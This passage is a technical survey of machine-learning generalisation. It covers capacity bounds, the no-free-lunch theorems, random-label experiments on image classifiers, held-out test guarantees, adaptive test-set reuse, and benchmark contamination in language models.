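Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the nineteen-number example, in which both f(x) = x and a cubic fitted the three training pairs. The straight lines a₁x + a₀ form a class of 19² = 361 functions that includes f(x) = x. The functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ form another class of 361 that includes the cubic. The bound is the same for both classes. Whichever of the two functions is the true rule, most samples of three or more points rule out every function in the other's class. A small class protects against overfitting, but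 we need some knowledge of the problem to tell which small class will avoid underfitting.

If someone builds the class after seeing the labels, |H| must count the functions in every class they might have built. This is because the second step of the proof has to cover every function that the learner might have returned, and different labels would have led to a different class. Counting only the functions in the cubic class therefore seems invalid, since its first two terms came from a function built to match the data. The same problem rules out choosing a class that contains only the cubic, for which ln|H| is zero.

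A class can also be large without treating all its functions equally. Wilson uses a version of the bound in which each function h gets a weight P(h), fixed in advance, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The term ln(1/P(h)) then replaces ln|H|. With equal weights this is the same number, but uneven weights give some functions in a huge class a strong guarantee at the expense of the others. (Bounds based on compressing a trained network work this way.)

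### From finite to infinite classes

Trained networks seldom have a training loss of exactly zero, and a class with real-valued weights has infinitely many functions. The classical theory handles both cases with uniform convergence. The training loss is a good estimate of the population loss for a function fixed in advance, but a learner chooses its function after seeing the examples, so it needs a guarantee that covers every function it might choose. A class has the uniform convergence property if, for every tolerance ε > 0 and every δ > 0, some number of examples is enough to bring the two losses within ε of each other for all functions in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever distribution the data come from.

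Finite classes have this property. For 2²⁰ functions, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the two losses differ by less than 9.4 percentage points for every function in the class. This bound is much looser than 1.7 per cent because it also covers functions that make mistakes on the training set.

In an infinite class, what matters is how many labellings the class can produce on a finite set of inputs. There are infinitely many softness rules, one for each t, but they produce only n + 1 labellings of n papayas. A class shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every labelling of them. Its VC dimension, a measure of capacity introduced earlier, is the size of the largest set it shatters. The softness rules have a VC dimension of 1 because they shatter any single papaya but no pair. No softness rule labels the softer papaya tasty and the firmer one not tasty.

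Once n exceeds the VC dimension d, the number of labellings stops doubling with each new input. Sauer's lemma limits it to about (en/d)^d, where e ≈ 2.718. With d = 10 and 1,000 inputs, the class can produce at most about 2⁸¹ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, so the proof can treat it much like a finite class. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, after whom the dimension is named, showed in 1971 how uniform convergence depends on it. For two labels, a class has the uniform convergence property if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². Halving the tolerance ε takes about four times as many examples.

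The VC dimension need not match the number of weights. Sterkenburg discusses the standard counterexample, the functions sin(αx), which have one weight and an infinite VC dimension. Suppose the inputs are 2, 4 and 8, and each is labelled by the sign of sin(αx). If α is π times a binary fraction, the fraction's first digit after the point determines the sign at 2, the second the sign at 4 and the third the sign at 8, with 0 for positive and 1 for negative. The binary fraction 0.0101, or 5/16, gives positive, negative, positive, and its last 1 keeps the sines away from zero. With α = 5π/16, the three sines are about 0.92, −0.71 and 1. More digits store more labels, so this one-weight class can fit any number of labels, and a perfect fit from it is as uninformative as one from a lookup table.

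### No free lunch

Without any restriction on the class of functions, the training data give no information about the remaining labels. Suppose that four inputs are missing from the training set and each has one of two labels. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label them, all consistent with the training data. Whatever a learner predicts, it makes no mistakes under one labelling, one mistake under four, two under six, three under four and four under one. Its average over the 16 labellings is two mistakes. A learner with different predictions would do well under different labellings, but its average would be the same.

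In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of this, called no-free-lunch theorems. With two labels, every learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong on average, when all labellings count equally. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) states that with k labels, the average share of mistakes is (k − 1)/k. In the nineteen-number example, about 288 quintillion functions fit the three training pairs, and they split evenly among the nineteen possible labels for the input 0.

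The usual textbook version of the no-free-lunch theorem concerns a single problem rather than an average over problems. For any learner that sees fewer than half of the possible inputs, there is a problem that some function solves perfectly but on which the learner's population loss is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof pairs up labellings that differ only at one unseen input. The learner receives the same training data under both labellings and makes the same prediction at that input, so it is wrong under exactly one of them. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives a machine-checked proof. The same argument explains why an infinite VC dimension rules out uniform convergence. A class with infinite VC dimension shatters some set of 2n inputs for every n, and n training examples from that set don't constrain the labels of the other inputs in it.

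These theorems are compatible with the finite-class bound. If 1,000 different inputs have labels set by fair coin tosses, the probability that any of 2²⁰ functions fits them all is at most 2⁻⁹⁸⁰. The bound still holds in this case, but it applies only to functions that fit the training data perfectly, and there would almost certainly be none.

### Are real problems like this?

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that averaging evenly over labellings amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If every labelling is equally likely, the next label is a coin toss however many labels one has already seen, so all learners do equally well on average. Wolpert's defence was that anyone who prefers one learner has to justify an uneven distribution, and that just as many uneven distributions favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply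 that Wolpert had to justify the even distribution too, and never did. They still accept a weaker conclusion, which needs no average, that no learner working from data alone succeeds on every problem on which some other learner succeeds.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, present evidence that the labels in real datasets are usually more compressible than random labels. They measure a dataset's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Nearly all labellings are incompressible, since at most one binary string in 2⁹⁹ has a program 100 bits shorter than the string. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress real labels. If a network gives the right label a probability of 0.99, a coding scheme can store that label in about 0.015 bits, whereas listing one of ten labels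 takes 3.3 bits. The total must also include the compressed network and the decoding program, because a network could store the labels in its weights. Even so, for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels, which would almost never happen with random labels.

In real problems, some inputs are also more likely than others. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) derives a no-free-lunch theorem for such uneven distributions using Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The original theorem does not apply when this entropy is known to be small, because its proof requires all inputs to be equally likely.

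This evidence shows that an average giving every function equal weight does not describe the problems people work on, but a learner still needs an inductive bias. Ebtekar and colleagues show that past success alone can't supply one. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each of which computes some function from the nineteen numbers to the nineteen numbers and dies if it gets the day's input wrong. If the first generation contains all functions in equal shares, those that survive three days do no better than chance on a new input on the fourth. The same counting argument applies to a learner that looks for a good bias in earlier problems. Goldblum and colleagues can show that real labels have been compressible so far. Expecting this to continue is reasonable, but it is itself an inductive bias. Whether labels are compressible also depends on the programming language, although the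 choice seldom matters much for large datasets and ordinary languages.

### Three meanings of "overfitting is the default"

The claim that large networks overfit by default can mean any of the following:

- Some setting of the weights fits the training data and fails on new data.
- Most functions that fit the training data fail on new data.
- Training usually returns a function that fits the training data and fails on new data.

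If a network is large enough to fit arbitrary labels on many more inputs than the training set contains, then some setting of its weights provably labels every training input correctly and many other inputs wrongly. How much these errors increase the population loss depends on how often those other inputs occur.

One can also prove that most functions that fit the training data fail on unseen inputs, provided that the number of inputs is finite and every function counts equally. Suppose that 1,000 inputs with two possible labels are missing from the training set. Of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions that fit the training data, only about one in seven billion gets at least 60 per cent of the unseen inputs right. This holds for any true rule, however simple, so the compressibility of real problems does not affect it. The count averages over fitting functions for a fixed true rule, unlike the no-free-lunch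 theorems, which average over true rules for a fixed learner.

The count predicts failure only for a learner that is equally likely to pick any function that fits the data. Training a network instead adjusts its weights, and many settings of the weights may compute one function while few or none compute another. Counting weight settings instead of functions can therefore change the prediction, and even then training need not return a typical setting. For a simple kind of linear classifier, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) find in *How abundant are good interpolators?* that gradient descent does better on new data than the vast majority of weight settings that fit the training data.

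The size of the class does not determine whether training usually returns a bad fit, so that has to be tested by experiment. Wilson compared degree-2 polynomials, degree-15 polynomials, and degree-15 polynomials with a penalty that grows with the power of x, on three artificial regression problems with training sets of various sizes. The penalised polynomials did at least as well as the other two in every case. Both kinds of degree-15 polynomial belong to the same class, which can match any labels on 16 different inputs, so the difference between them is due to the penalty alone, which Wilson designed to favour low powers of x. Networks often train without any comparable penalty, so only experiments on networks can show which kinds of fit their training tends to produce.

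## Do networks trained in practice fit pure noise?

A large network can represent bad fits, but these would hardly matter if gradient descent could not fit meaningless labels. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers on random labels to test whether it could.

### The randomisation experiments

They trained networks on the original CIFAR-10 photographs and on five altered versions of the dataset:

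- Partly corrupted labels: with probability p, an image gets a label drawn at random from the ten categories.
- Random labels: every image gets a random label.
- Shuffled pixels: one fixed rearrangement of the pixels applies to all training and test images.
- Random pixels: each image gets its own rearrangement.
- Gaussian noise: random values with the same mean and variance as the real pixels replace the pictures.

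A version of Inception, a convolutional network, reached 100 per cent training accuracy in every case without any change to the learning rate or other training settings. The random labels stayed fixed between epochs, so the network could learn them over repeated passes through the dataset. This took only a few times longer than learning the true labels. The table gives the results without regularisation for Inception, AlexNet (an older convolutional network) and two fully connected networks, whose structure does not reflect how pixels are arranged.

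| Network | Weights | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

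The networks trained on random labels did no better on the test images than guessing, which would get 10 per cent right. They could not have done better, because the random labels had no relation to the images.

When some of the labels were corrupted, training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, but test error rose steadily as more labels were corrupted, up to 90 per cent. The networks learned the pattern that remained and also fitted the wrong labels. Part of the rise in test error must come from having fewer correct labels to learn from, and the experiment does not separate this from the harm done by fitting the wrong ones.

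Inception's training loss began to fall sooner on random pixels and Gaussian noise than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images are further apart from one another than photographs of the same category are, which makes it easier for the network to learn arbitrary labels for them.

They also gave random labels to the 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. A larger Inception network got 95.20 per cent of these labels right, again with settings chosen for the true labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11 per cent, against 0.1 per cent for guessing.

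### Why the classical explanations fail

It was already clear that the full hypothesis class of such a network is too large for the classical guarantees. But training might reach only a small part of the class, and the guarantees could then apply to that part. In a 2021 republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the same team calls the size of this reachable part the effective capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues spell out why the random labels defeat this way out:

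1. Suppose that the functions training can reach form a simple class. Then, with high probability, the training loss is close to the population loss for all of them, whatever distribution the labels come from.
2. If the labels are random, every function has a population loss of 0.9, counted as the share of mistakes.
3. The training loss should therefore also be about 0.9. In fact it was 0.

The VC dimension is one way to make "simple" precise. If training could fit only one in a thousand labellings of the images, it would have had a 0.1 per cent chance of fitting a randomly drawn one. Its success therefore suggests that it can fit a large share of all labellings. With two categories, Sauer's lemma implies that a class that produces half of all labellings of 50,000 images must shatter some set of 25,000 of them, meaning that it can produce every possible labelling of that set. Its VC dimension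 is then at least half the number of examples, far too high for a useful guarantee of generalisation.

Rademacher complexity measures the ability to fit noise even more directly. Write the two labels as +1 and −1, and let σ₁, …, σₙ be the results of n fair coin tosses, also written as +1 and −1. The Rademacher complexity of a class H on the inputs x₁, …, xₙ is

R = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ·h(xᵢ) ],

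where the expectation is over the coin tosses. The average inside the brackets is 1 if h matches every toss and 0 if it matches half of them, so R measures how well the best function in the class can match pure noise. (For infinite classes, a supremum replaces the maximum.) For the papaya taster's softness rules, R is about 0.31 with 20 papayas and 0.05 with 1,000. For a class that contains every lookup table, it is 1 however many papayas there are.

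A standard theorem bounds the generalisation gap by R plus a term that shrinks as n grows. With 1,000 papayas and δ = 0.05, the softness rules have a gap of at most about 9 percentage points. For networks that fit random labels perfectly, R is close to 1, so the theorem allows a gap of 100 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues used ten categories, but they see no reason to expect a different outcome with two.

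Uniform stability is a property of the training procedure rather than the class. A procedure is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing one training example never changes the loss on any input by more than β, whatever the dataset. The expected gap is then at most β. Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer had earlier used this idea to bound the gap for short training runs. But the gap on random labels was about 0.9, so β must be at least about 0.9 for the training procedure used here. The same β applies to every dataset, so the bound for the true labels is also at least about 0.9.

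The republished paper turns this into a general test. A measure that has the same value for true and random labels cannot explain why a network generalises from one and not the other. Some older tools pass this test, including a bound Wilson points to, which gives each function h a weight P(h) and depends on the function that training returns. The bound is small if training on true labels returns a function that compresses well, but a function that stores random labels cannot be compressed below the size of those labels.

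### The role of regularisation

Regularisation might have kept training away from bad fits when the labels were real. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with and without three common regularisation methods. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as random crops. Weight decay penalises large weights, and dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training.

On CIFAR-10, Inception had a test accuracy of 89.05 per cent with random crops and weight decay, and 85.75 per cent with neither. Weight decay alone added only 0.3 percentage points. The effect was much larger on ImageNet, where turning off data augmentation, dropout and weight decay lowered test accuracy from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent. With data augmentation alone, accuracy was 72.95 per cent. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisation is not necessary for generalisation, because even 59.80 per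 cent is far above chance, though the 18-point loss is still a good reason to use it.

"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" found explicit regularisation insufficient to control generalisation error, because it often failed to prevent networks from fitting noise. On CIFAR-10, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random labels perfectly with weight decay, although AlexNet did not. On ImageNet, training accuracy on random labels was 87.81 per cent with weight decay and 91.18 per cent with both weight decay and dropout. These results apply to penalties of ordinary strength, since a heavy enough penalty would stop any network from fitting noise. The random-label results in the paper's tables come from runs without data augmentation, the method that helped most on true labels.

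Changing the architecture affected test accuracy more than any of these methods did. The fully connected network with three hidden layers has more weights than Inception, and both fit true and random labels perfectly. Yet when trained on true labels without regularisation, the fully connected network reaches 52 per cent test accuracy and Inception reaches 86 per cent, a difference that neither size nor the ability to fit noise can explain.

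### Kernel machines and Gaussian processes

The effect is not specific to deep networks. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs,

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ·K(xᵢ, x).

The Gaussian kernel is K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²) and the Laplacian kernel is K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖/σ), where σ is now a fixed width. Fitting n labels exactly means solving n linear equations for the n coefficients αᵢ, and these equations always have exactly one solution if the inputs are distinct. Zhang and colleagues did this for the MNIST handwritten digits with no regularisation. It took less than three minutes and gave a test error of 1.2 per cent, which regularisation did not improve.

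Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, found the same pattern in kernel machines. On six real datasets, machines that fitted the training data exactly were at or near their best on test data. Even when the researchers corrupted 80 per cent of the MNIST labels, the machines fitted all the training labels and still did well above chance on new images.

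The Laplacian kernel fits noise much more easily than the Gaussian kernel. On MNIST, the Laplacian machine needed 4 epochs to fit the true labels and 7 to fit random ones, whereas the Gaussian machine needed 20 and 873. Yet their test performance was very similar, with or without added noise. In this comparison at least, fitting noise more easily did not make generalisation worse.

Wilson and Pavel Izmailov repeated the random-label experiment with a Gaussian process in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020). A Gaussian process starts from a probability distribution over functions, here one that favours smooth functions, and updates it on the data. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, it reached 100 per cent training accuracy and 10.4 per cent test accuracy. On the true labels, the figures were 72.8 and 54.3 per cent. The replication is incomplete because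 the run that generalised did not fit its training data perfectly.

Wilson and Izmailov also estimated the marginal likelihood, the probability that the initial distribution assigns to the observed labels. It fell as they corrupted more labels, both for a Gaussian process on two CIFAR-10 categories and for a neural network. The initial distribution allows for random labels but makes them less likely than real ones. Wilson concludes that nothing about generalisation needed rethinking. The replications show that a model does not need depth to fit noise and still generalise from real data, but they do not explain why Inception does so much better on photographs than a fully connected network.

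### How much noise can training fit?

Inception had 33 weights for every CIFAR-10 training image. Each random label carries about 3.3 bits, so the 50,000 labels total roughly 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per weight. Training can fail when there is more noise to fit.

In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured how many examples networks could fit by training them from scratch on larger and larger samples until the networks no longer reached 100 per cent training accuracy. They checked that each run had reached a minimum of the loss and had not just stopped too early, and they repeated failed runs from three new random starts. With random labels, the networks fitted significantly fewer images than they had weights, although the number of images grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Stochastic gradient descent,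 which uses a few examples at a time, fitted more images than gradient descent on the full dataset, even though many researchers regard its randomness as a form of regularisation.

For language models, researchers measure the limit in bits by training on random sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports a capacity of 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so training uses only a small part of the available precision. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies a similar method to small transformers and finds about 0.8 bits per weight, so the figure depends considerably on the model and the training set-up.

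Some training runs store nothing measurable. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a finished language model, on random token sequences. With the largest dataset, adapters on several models had not stored a single sequence after 16,000 training steps, by a measure that ignores partly learned sequences. On one model, training still reduced the number of bits needed to encode random sequences the adapter had never seen, from 1,068 to about 840. The adapter had learned the overall statistics of random tokens, which all the sequences share, without memorising any of the sequences.

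### Random labels and real ones

Networks trained on images with random labels also learn something about the images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. In some set-ups, the network learned the second set faster than one starting from random weights, whether the new labels were real or random. They scaled the weights back to their original size after the first round, so larger weights do not explain the faster learning.

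Researchers trace part of the speed-up from pretraining on random labels to the network's first layer. During pretraining, the directions in which this layer's weights vary most align with the directions in which small patches of the images vary most. This alignment depends only on the inputs, so it doesn't require meaningful labels. With other starting weights and a different number of random categories, pretraining slowed later training, because the later layers had become specialised and more of their ReLU units returned zero on the new images. Final test accuracy on real labels was lower with pretraining than without it in both the faster and the slower example.

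The random-label experiments show that a network can memorise a whole dataset, but not that it does so when the labels are real. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that networks fit many more images with true labels than with random ones, and that the size of the difference predicts how well they generalise. Convolutional networks could even fit more correctly labelled images than they had weights. This makes sense if a network has learned a pattern that already gives the right label for many of the images added to its training set. But a network can also learn a pattern for most images, memorise the rest, and still reach 100 per cent training accuracy.

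## What does held-out performance establish, and when does it mislead?

Inception fitted true and random labels equally well, and only its accuracy on the test images distinguished the two cases. Because test examples aren't used in training, accuracy on them also gives a guarantee about accuracy on new data, and this guarantee holds for a network of any size.

### The guarantee

Take a finished network f, and only then draw m test examples independently from the source D. Suppose that the loss on each example is between 0 and 1. The m losses are then independent random numbers. Each has the population loss L(f; D) as its expected value, and their average is the test loss L(f; T). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits how far such an average can stray from its expected value. For every ε > 0,

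P( |L(f; T) − L(f; D)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|L(f; T) − L(f; D)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2m ).

With 10,000 test examples, the test loss is within √(3.69/20,000) ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points, of the population loss at 95 per cent confidence. Halving this margin requires four times as many examples.

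The number of weights does not appear in this formula, so a straight line and a network with a trillion weights get the same 1.4 points. The finite-class bound for CIFAR-10 came to 46 because it had to cover every function that the weights could compute, whereas the held-out bound covers only the one function that training returned. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) describes the independent draws from D as the only unverifiable assumption. The procedure also requires the learner to commit to a classifier without knowing the test examples.

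Hoeffding's inequality gives somewhat wider margins than necessary for counts of mistakes, which follow a binomial distribution. In Langford's example, a classifier makes 38 mistakes on 100 examples. At 90 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true error rate between 26 and 50 per cent, while an exact calculation gives 30 to 47 per cent. The difference is larger for classifiers with low error rates. With 500 mistakes on 10,000 examples, the exact 95 per cent margin is only about 0.4 percentage points.

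The guarantee extends to a choice among k models, provided the list is complete before anyone sees a test score. As in the proof for finite classes, the probabilities of error add up, so ln(2k/δ) replaces ln(2/δ). The margin grows from 1.4 points for one model to 2.3 for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. This margin holds for all the models at once, including the one with the best score, though that score tends to overstate its model's accuracy. If 1,000 classifiers guess independently between two labels on 10,000 examples, the best of them will get about 51.6 per cent right, although none will do better than 50 per cent on new data.

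### Choosing models in response to test scores

Researchers usually test a model, look at the score, change something and test again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain why this weakens the guarantee that a held-out score provides. The new model depends on the earlier scores, which depend on the test examples, so it is no longer independent of the examples used to test it.

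A guarantee is still possible, but k must now count every model the researcher could have ended up with. Suppose that after each test, the researcher learns only whether the latest model beat a target. After 1,000 tests there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of answers, and each could lead to a different final model. With k = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the margin for 10,000 test examples is 19 points, compared with 2.3 for a fixed list of 1,000 models.

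Dwork and colleagues show by experiment that using a holdout set to choose variables can make its accuracy estimate misleading. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random variables each, gave every example one of two labels at random, and split the data into equal training and holdout sets. Their simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and passed a threshold in both. The analyst then took the 500 of these with the largest correlations in the training set and combined them in an unweighted vote. The resulting classifier was over 63 per cent accurate on the holdout set, but no classifier could do better than 50 per cent on fresh data.

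Simple arithmetic accounts for the 63 per cent. On the holdout set, each selected variable favours the right label by chance, by about 0.015 standard deviations. Over 500 variables, this adds up to about 7.6, while the random variation in the vote has a standard deviation of √500, or about 22. A normal variable with that mean and standard deviation is positive about 63 per cent of the time. The analyst used the holdout set only to check variables one at a time, and never trained on it in the ordinary sense. Cross-validation would not have helped, because it too would have used the same data to select the variables and test the result.

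One remedy is to reveal less about the holdout set. Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares a model's average on the training set with its average on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst sees only the training figure. Otherwise, the analyst sees the holdout figure with random noise added. In the same experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false discovery, and when the researchers made 20 of the variables truly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed a similar safeguard for competitions in *The Ladder* (2015), which updates a competitor's public score only when a submission clearly improves on the previous best. Because such improvements are rare, competitors learn little about the holdout set from their scores. If at most ten of the 1,000 yes-or-no answers above can be "yes", the margin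 falls from 19 points to 5.4.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the scores still reflected performance on new images. The team built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as possible. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 images from Flickr, uploaded in a similar period to the originals, and paid online workers to check them under nearly the same instructions.

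Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. The difference between the old test loss L(f; T) and the new one L(f; T′) has three parts:

- Reuse: L(f; T) − L(f; D), the amount by which years of tuning on T have made the old score too good.
- Changed distribution: L(f; D) − L(f; D′), where D′ is the source of the new images.
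- Chance: L(f; D′) − L(f; T′), the sampling error of the new test set.

Chance accounts for about one point on ImageNet. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared many models. The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new images, and the better models lost less. This counts against reuse as the main cause, because later models should then have lost more, since their designers had more old scores to learn from, and progress on the old images should have brought little or no progress on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times the old one minus 72.7 points, so a model that scored 90 per cent on the old images would score about 79 on the new ones, and one that scored 95 would score about 88. On ImageNet, each point gained on the old images brought 1.1 points on the new ones.

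A shift towards harder images can produce this pattern without any reuse. Recht and colleagues illustrate it with a model in which each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A classifier with skill s gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy over all images is then

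Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

When σ = 1 and μ rises from 0 to 0.5, the accuracy of a classifier with skill 1.5 falls from 86 to 76 per cent, and that of a classifier with skill 2.5 falls from 96 to 92 per cent. The classifiers' ranking stays the same, and the better one loses less accuracy.

There is also direct evidence that small changes in how test images are selected affect accuracy. Recht and colleagues made two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled candidates, favouring images that more workers had picked as examples of the category. In the main set, an average of 73 per cent of workers had picked each image, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set. Accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original when the average was 85 per cent, and 2.1 points higher when it was 93 per cent. This does not fully explain the drop on the main set, because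 workers picked the original images only 71 per cent of the time, so the main set should have been slightly easier by this measure. The researchers also could not rule out that reuse of the original test set had lowered all models' new scores by about the same amount.

### Evidence from Kaggle

Kaggle competitions provide a more direct test for the effects of reuse. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public part, whose scores competitors see throughout, and a private part, whose scores they see only at the end. Both parts come from the same distribution, so a systematic difference between the two scores suggests an effect of reuse. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

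Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In all but one, public and private accuracy were close to equal across the submissions, and the organisers of the exception confirmed that its public and private test sets came from different distributions. Among the top tenth of submissions, where reuse of the public test set should do most harm, the typical effect was still less than one percentage point. Two further competitions had larger gaps, but one had a public test set of only 90 examples and the other drew all its data from seven people. There were still more small discrepancies than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so the effect of reuse is probably not zero.

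*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes these results as deeply surprising. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) expresses more concern and shows competitions in which public and private scores diverged widely, but it picked some of them for having the largest gaps. Test sets in popular competitions are also often very large. Among competitions scored by accuracy, the one with the most submissions (35,247) had 249,344 public test examples. For a fixed list of 35,247 models and a test set of that size, the guarantee allows an error of only about half a percentage point.

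Small test sets leave a wider margin of error. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), by 2024 the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest built on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. With 100 tasks, the margin is 14 points for a single model and 25 for the best of 10,000, if all 10,000 were chosen before any was tested. The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

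### Test questions in the training data

Reusing a test set leaks information about it through the scores. Contamination leaks it more directly, because the training data contains the test items or close copies of them. Language models learn from text collected across the internet, where many benchmarks are published with their answers. A model can then do well on a question because it has memorised the answer, and the held-out guarantee doesn't apply because the examples were not held out.

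Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied the ImageNet approach to GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and checked that the two sets were equally hard. People asked to spot the new problem among five succeeded 22 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing, and annotators given 15 minutes for each set solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), which suggests partial memorisation.

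The best models of 2024 showed almost no drop. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems. Contamination had inflated its score, but most of the score reflected an ability to solve new problems.

Later studies deliberately added test questions to the training data and measured the effect. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained language models from scratch on data containing different numbers of copies of multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, the ratio recommended by the Chinchilla scaling study.

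| Weights | Not in training data | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies of the questions added about 15 points for the two larger models, but the effect faded as training continued on fresh text. When the questions appeared early in a long run of the smallest model, even 144 copies eventually left no measurable advantage. Bordt and colleagues also added four copies to the training of a model with 7 billion weights, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing through 13 per cent of the remaining training removed 87 per cent of that gain. Many current models train on far more than 20 tokens per weight, so a few copies early in training may do little harm, but the effect of copies added near the end has less time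 to fade.

The effect also depends on the type of question. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million weights on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test set from MATH, a collection of competition problems for which a model has to write out a solution. The share of problems solved barely changed with up to ten copies, but jumped at around 100. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2 per cent of the training text, far more than an accidental leak would usually contribute. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, accuracy fell to nearly zero, so the models had memorised solutions without learning to solve the problems. Sampling the output more randomly also removed much of the gain, since one wrong token can stop a model from reproducing the rest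 of a memorised solution.

Rewording does not always expose contamination, however. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used 2,048 programming tasks with four possible answers each, where the right answer depended on an arbitrary code that could not be worked out from the task. Singh trained one adapter on the answers to half the tasks and another on the answers to the other half, then compared the two on every task. Without exposure, accuracy was 25 per cent, the same as guessing. Exposure raised it by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. Paraphrasing the tasks left the gain almost unchanged, and a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points remained after the tasks were restructured. These models had memorised a link between a code and an answer, which survives a change of wording, whereas Schaeffer's models had memorised long passages of text.

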